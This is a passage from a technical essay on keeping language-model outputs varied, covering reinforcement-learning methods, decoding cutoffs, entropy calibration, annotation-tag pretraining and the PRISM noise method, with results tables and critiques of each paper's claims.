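| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, LiveCodeBench | 35.1 | 32.8 | 37.4 |

FlowRL's gains were uneven. On AMC 2023, one of the six benchmarks, the 7B model scored 54.5 percent with FlowRL and 64.5 percent with GRPO. GPT-4o-mini rated FlowRL's solutions to competition problems as almost twice as diverse as PPO's, which were the most diverse among the other methods. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether any answer appeared at a prescribed rate.

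A test in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that FlowRL may not reach its optimum. Small policies trained with either GRPO or FlowRL on a grid with four equally rewarding regions put most of their probability on one region. FlowRL's target treats equal rewards equally, so its exponential form can't explain the preference for one region.

Their own method, IPS-GRPO, found all four regions. It divides each answer's reward by the answer's frequency in the group. Common answers normally receive more updates simply because they appear more often, and the division cancels this advantage. In theory, training settles at

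$$q_i=\frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}$$

so rewards of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would produce the parks target exactly. Small groups make this less accurate. In a group of eight, any answer that appears has a measured frequency of at least 12.5 percent. An answer with a target of 5 percent would therefore earn too little each time it appeared, and would tend to die out.

### Where a reward could contain the target

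All these methods need a reward that reflects how often an answer should appear, but the usual rewards don't. A program that checks correctness gives every right answer a 1, so a method that samples in proportion to reward makes them all equally likely. A GFlowNet does this for each exact text, so an answer with ten acceptable wordings would appear ten times as often as an answer with one. A reward model scores quality, so a score of 0.6 for "more" doesn't indicate whether 60 percent of residents hold that view.

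If someone knows the target probabilities, reinforcement learning can use them, as in the training by Arabi and colleagues. Kulkarni and colleagues also use reinforcement learning to match distributions. Set reinforcement learning could pursue the same objective as Arabi and colleagues by scoring each set at twice the average target probability of its samples, minus the share of pairs that match. But if the probabilities for a short list of answers are available from a formula or a survey, fine-tuning on them directly is simpler.

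The reward is more useful when a program can score any answer but can't easily draw samples from the target. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* gives the example of filling in a missing sentence between "The cat was hungry" and "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry". A language model writes from left to right, so it can't directly sample a middle sentence that takes the ending into account. But it can calculate the probability of the complete text with any proposed middle, such as "She ate a mouse". That probability is proportional to how often the sentence should appear, so it can serve as the reward without human data or a list of possible sentences. The target here is the language model's own distribution, including any errors.

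## Keeping longer, open-ended answers varied

A model can't be trained on exact target probabilities for stories, as it can for the 50 US states, because nobody can list every good story about, say, a letter found in an attic, or specify how often each should appear. A story also takes hundreds of tokens, so small errors in the model's probabilities have many chances to build up.

Suppose a story has ten points at which two continuations are equally good, such as whether a letter comes from a relative or a stranger, so there are 1,024 possible stories. The table shows what happens if the model favours one continuation at every point. The effective number of stories is the inverse of the collision probability, which is the chance that two samples are the same story.

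| Probability of the favoured continuation, % | Frequency of the most common story, % | Effective number of stories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 1,024 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 692 |
| 70 | 2.8 | 232 |
| 80 | 10.7 | 47 |
| 90 | 34.9 | 7 |

At 60 percent, the model still has two thirds of its variety and its stories don't yet look repetitive, but their frequencies are already wrong, with the most common story $1.5^{10}\approx 58$ times as frequent as the rarest.

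### What a story can be faithful to

When the frequencies of possible answers aren't known, a model can be faithful only in a looser sense, by varying its answers about as much as human writers or its own base model do. Skobelev and colleagues used humans as the reference, comparing the structure of generated programs with that of programmers' solutions.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares stories that people posted in reply to 44 prompts on a Reddit forum for amateur fiction with stories that ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, wrote for the same prompts. The test takes one story as a reference and asks which of two others has the more similar narrative. When one of the two came from the same model as the reference, it was the more similar one 80 to 90 percent of the time for most of the larger models. When the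 reference and one candidate were both by people, the human candidate was the more similar one only 30.8 percent of the time, so a person's story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's.

The automatic method used for these comparisons agreed with human annotators on 82 percent of a sample of 100. The scores also depend on which other writers are in the comparison, so the human figure isn't a fixed measure of human variety. With a different automatic judge, it was 6.8 percent alongside the leading commercial models and 50 percent alongside three small Olmo models.

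The usual remedies did little. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 barely changed the same-model figure for an Olmo model after preference training, though it lowered the figure from 99.2 to 76.9 percent when the model had received only supervised fine-tuning. Thennal D K and Hatzel also showed each model all the earlier stories and asked for one as different as possible, but the models' stories were still much closer to one another than to human ones.

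A base model is a more convenient yardstick because researchers can sample it as often as they like, but some of its variety is a defect. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared how unpredictable a model's own text is to it (its entropy) with how unpredictable human text is to it (its log loss). The paper uses "calibrated" in another sense, to mean that the two are equal. In base models, entropy per token rose above log loss as the text grew longer. This is probably because any odd token the model generates becomes part of the text it continues from, which takes it further from its training data.

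Larger models had almost the same problem. The fitted trend implies that a model ten times as large would reduce this error by only about 11 percent for prose, though by half for code. Instruction tuning and lowering the temperature both reduced the entropy, but they also made human text less probable under the model. The three researchers prove that the entropy can be corrected without making human text less probable, if one can predict how much entropy will follow each possible token. Their procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every token at every position.

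Fully restoring a base model's variety would therefore bring back some incoherence. A developer wants the range of subjects and plots without the drift.

### Why decoding settings trade validity for variety

Most chatbot software limits drift by discarding unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Top-p adds tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a threshold. Min-p keeps tokens with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. All three rely on good continuations being among the most probable.

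Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested this assumption by forcing a model to use a particular next token, letting it complete the answer and having a second model judge the result. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B had begun a story with "In". The token ranked 201st led to a good story about "Obsidian City", and the one ranked 208th led to "Ineeded to write a story, so I did." The token ranked 10,002nd led to another story with top marks, so any cutoff that allows that token also allows the one ranked 208th.

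The researchers repeated this test of order calibration (whether valid tokens outrank invalid ones) over three successive tokens, with prompts from *NoveltyBench*. Even the best possible cutoffs excluded valid tokens or included invalid ones, and the trade-off worsened with each token. Larger models did only slightly better. These losses multiply over an answer, so if a cutoff keeps 80 percent of the valid continuations at each of ten steps, only $0.8^{10}\approx 11$ percent of the valid answers remain possible.

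To estimate how much variety cutoffs lose, the researchers sampled the first two tokens only from those the judge had marked as valid, then let the model continue normally. The average distance in meaning between answers was 0.40. The best cutoff settings that kept at least 80 percent of answers valid reached 0.33 with top-k, 0.29 with min-p and 0.25 with top-p. The reported spreads of 0.11 to 0.15 are about as large as these gaps, and the judge agreed with human labels only 81 percent of the time.

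Temperature has a separate problem, which concerns the shape of the distribution. If $H$ is the entropy of the model's valid answers and $|V|$ is the number of valid answers that exist, the paper defines diversity as

$$\mathrm{Div}=\frac{e^{H}}{|V|}$$

This equals 1 when all valid answers are equally likely. A model achieves that if it gives each token a probability proportional to the number of valid answers that begin with the text so far followed by that token. The paper calls this shape calibration. The token tree in Calibration Fine-Tuning follows the same rule when its targets are uniform.

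Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that poor shape calibration limits diversity in a simplified case where all valid tokens rank above all invalid ones and each token is a fixed fraction as likely as the one above it. The probabilities must fall steeply to keep invalid tokens rare, so they also fall steeply among the valid tokens. For the ten two-way choices above, the upper bound is 248 effective stories ($e^H$) out of 1,024 if 90 percent of answers must be valid, and 21 if 99 percent must be.

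The bound doesn't apply to a model whose probabilities are level across the valid tokens and then drop sharply. Fine-tuning on exact targets teaches roughly this shape for short lists. On easy tasks, knowing where to place the cutoff can be enough. When Llama 3.1 8B had to name a random US state, a cutoff set to the number of valid tokens at each step achieved full validity and full diversity. On lists of digits with a restriction on their sum, the same cutoff fell short because some invalid tokens outranked valid ones. Stories probably have both problems, an unknown cutoff and misranked tokens. The paper diagnoses these problems but offers no remedy. Two other projects from 2026 try to fix them through training.

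### Choosing the subject before writing

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* separates what a model writes about from how it writes. If $z$ is the subject matter of a response, the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z R(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z)$$

$R$ is the choice of subject and $Q$ is the writing. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both, so training on a narrow set of example responses also narrows the range of subjects the model chooses.

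The method makes $z$ visible as a short list of tags, such as "LOCATION:Baghdad". Before pretraining, another language model reads each passage in the training data and writes tags for its topic, setting, characters and so on. The new model trains on the tags followed by the passage, so it learns to predict tags from whatever came before. Each fine-tuning example has a prompt, tags and a response. Only the response counts towards the loss, except in 0.3 percent of examples, where the tag names also count to keep the format stable. For each request, the model samples new tags before it writes, so repeated requests give different responses. The software then removes the tags.

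The researchers pretrained models with up to 2.5 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on about 939,000 instruction examples. To measure variety, they had a judge model give each story a one-word label for each of eight features, such as genre or location, and used the average entropy of these labels as the score.

| Variety of stories | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
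| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| With annotations | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| With annotations, but no tags at sampling | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |
| Share of the loss avoided, % | 73 | 56 | 85 |

The paper's headline claim of a sixfold reduction in lost variety applies only to the largest model. That model's lead over ordinary fine-tuning at temperature 1 was 0.71 instead of 1.42 when GPT-5.4 labeled the stories, so the size of the benefit depends on the judge.

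Most of the benefit disappeared when the model skipped the tags at sampling time. Tagged pretraining also matters. A 1B model trained on tags only during fine-tuning scored 7.06, less than halfway from ordinary fine-tuning to the full method. But that experiment also counted the tags towards the loss, so it changed two things at once.

Standard test scores barely changed. At 2.5B, average accuracy on nine reasoning and knowledge tests was 62.3 percent with annotations and 62.4 percent without, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 36.4 percent with them and 35.4 percent without. A judge rated the stories as more varied at a given level of quality. The writing is still weak by current standards. For example, one printed story introduces a woman called Amira and then gives the characters' names as Mir Hussein and Abbey.

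The method aims to preserve the spread of topics in the pretraining data, whatever the fine-tuning data contains. In a controlled test, researchers fine-tuned models on about 200,000 stories with 5, 14 or 48 equally common topics. The variety of topics in the output closely followed the data with ordinary fine-tuning, but changed much less with annotations. This protects variety when the examples are narrow, but it would be a disadvantage if a developer had deliberately chosen examples with the right mix of topics.

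Tagging the pretraining data took about three days on eight H100 processors, longer than the two days needed to pretrain the largest model. But the same tags can be reused for models of any size. Nobody has yet shown that the variety remains after preference training or reinforcement learning.

### Noise in the prompt

In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started from finished instruction-tuned models. They collected stories for 10,000 prompts from eight larger models and discarded the poor stories. A program grouped the rest for each prompt by meaning and chose four that covered as many groups as possible.

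The second part of the method adds random noise to the prompt. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. PRISM adds a small amount of Gaussian noise to the embeddings of special tokens, such as those that mark the start of a turn, and leaves the user's words unchanged. It draws new noise each time, both in training and when the model answers a user. This is meant to teach the model to use the noise to choose among the four kinds of story.

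The researchers drew 30 stories for each of 100 test prompts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on Reddit story prompts, with variety measured by embeddings and quality by judge models, both out of 100:

| Method | Variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Fine-tuning on four random stories per prompt | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| The same, with noise only at sampling | 33.4 | 40.5 |
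| Random stories, noise throughout | 36.8 | 42.2 |
| Selected stories, no noise | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| Selected stories, noise only in training | 37.7 | 45.4 |
| PRISM (selected stories, noise throughout) | 41.4 | 51.0 |
| Verbalized sampling | 42.1 | 42.3 |

PRISM had the highest quality of the tested methods here and in three other combinations of model and task, though in one case its lead was only 0.3 points. Verbalized sampling gave slightly more varied answers in most of these combinations, but its stories scored 5 to 9 points lower for quality.

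The paper's results leave it unclear how much selecting varied stories increases variety by itself. In the table, the selection seems to account for most of the gain in variety, and the noise for most of the gain in quality. But elsewhere in the paper, variety was only 32.2 with selected stories and very weak noise, although it should be close to the 40.1 reached with no noise. An older method that trained on the same selected stories, with noise on every token, scored 31.5.

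The explanation for the noise is also doubtful. Xu and colleagues argue that a model can do about as well in training by letting the noise pick one of the four stories as by ignoring the noise. But the program draws the noise independently of the story, so the noise gives no information about which story comes next. A model that ignores it and gives each story a probability of one quarter has an average loss of $\ln 4\approx 1.39$. If the noise instead leads it to give one story 70 percent and the others 10 percent each, the average loss is

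$$-\tfrac14\ln 0.7-\tfrac34\ln 0.1\approx 1.82$$

The loss therefore rewards the model for ignoring the noise. The researchers acknowledge that the objective has this optimum, and attribute the behaviour they see to training that stops before reaching it. Turning the noise off at sampling time lowered both scores, but that could also happen if the model had become used to noisy prompts. A more direct test would reuse the same noise for many samples and check whether the stories became more alike.

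Too much noise damages the writing. Doubling the noise raised variety from 41.4 to 43.6 but lowered quality from 51.0 to 45.3. Ten times as much noise lowered quality to 34.0, below the untrained model's score.

For the prompt about a letter in an attic, nine of ten stories from the ordinarily fine-tuned model followed nearly the same plot and ended in a tearful resolution with a lost relative. Ten PRISM stories included family secrets, a time loop, a thriller and a quiet literary piece. The heroine is called Sarah in all four stories printed at length, one from the ordinary model and three from PRISM.

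PRISM makes the distribution of stories more diffuse without trying to match how often people write each kind. If the program selects both a rare kind of story and a common one, it gives them the same weight, much as diversity-weighted rewards favour equal shares. The source stories come from language models, so they may lack kinds of story that people would write.

### Reinforcement learning after PRISM

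Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model tries, so a more varied starting model might learn more from it. Xu and colleagues tested this in mathematics and programming. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on four varied solutions per problem for most of the data, then applied GRPO to this model and to an ordinarily fine-tuned one. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved in at least one of 64 attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. AMC and AIME are mathematics contests, HumanEval is a programming test, and HumanEval+ is a stricter version of it.

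| Solved in 64 attempts, % | Ordinary, temperature 0.3 | PRISM, temperature 0.3 | Ordinary, temperature 0.7 | PRISM, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 65.0 → 92.5 | 75.0 → 95.0 | 85.0 → 87.5 | 92.5 → 92.5 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 16.7 → 28.3 | 23.3 → 35.0 | 30.0 → 33.3 | 28.3 → 38.3 |
| HumanEval | 89.1 → 88.3 | 91.4 → 92.0 | 93.7 → 92.0 | 93.0 → 93.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 83.7 → 82.3 | 85.9 → 85.4 | 87.1 → 84.8 | 87.2 → 89.0 |

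After reinforcement learning, the PRISM model scored higher than the ordinary model in all eight comparisons. The ordinary model's programming scores fell in all four results, while PRISM's fell in only one. Before reinforcement learning, PRISM was slightly behind on AIME and HumanEval at temperature 0.7, although the paper says it was ahead everywhere.

Many of these differences are small. The two AIME contests have 60 problems between them, so a 5-point lead is three problems. The PRISM run also kept adding noise during reinforcement learning, so the starting model alone may not explain the better results. Solving more problems in 64 attempts is also only indirect evidence of variety. Xu and colleagues found that PRISM's programs used more distinct algorithms per problem than the ordinary model's, but they compared the fine-tuned models before reinforcement learning.
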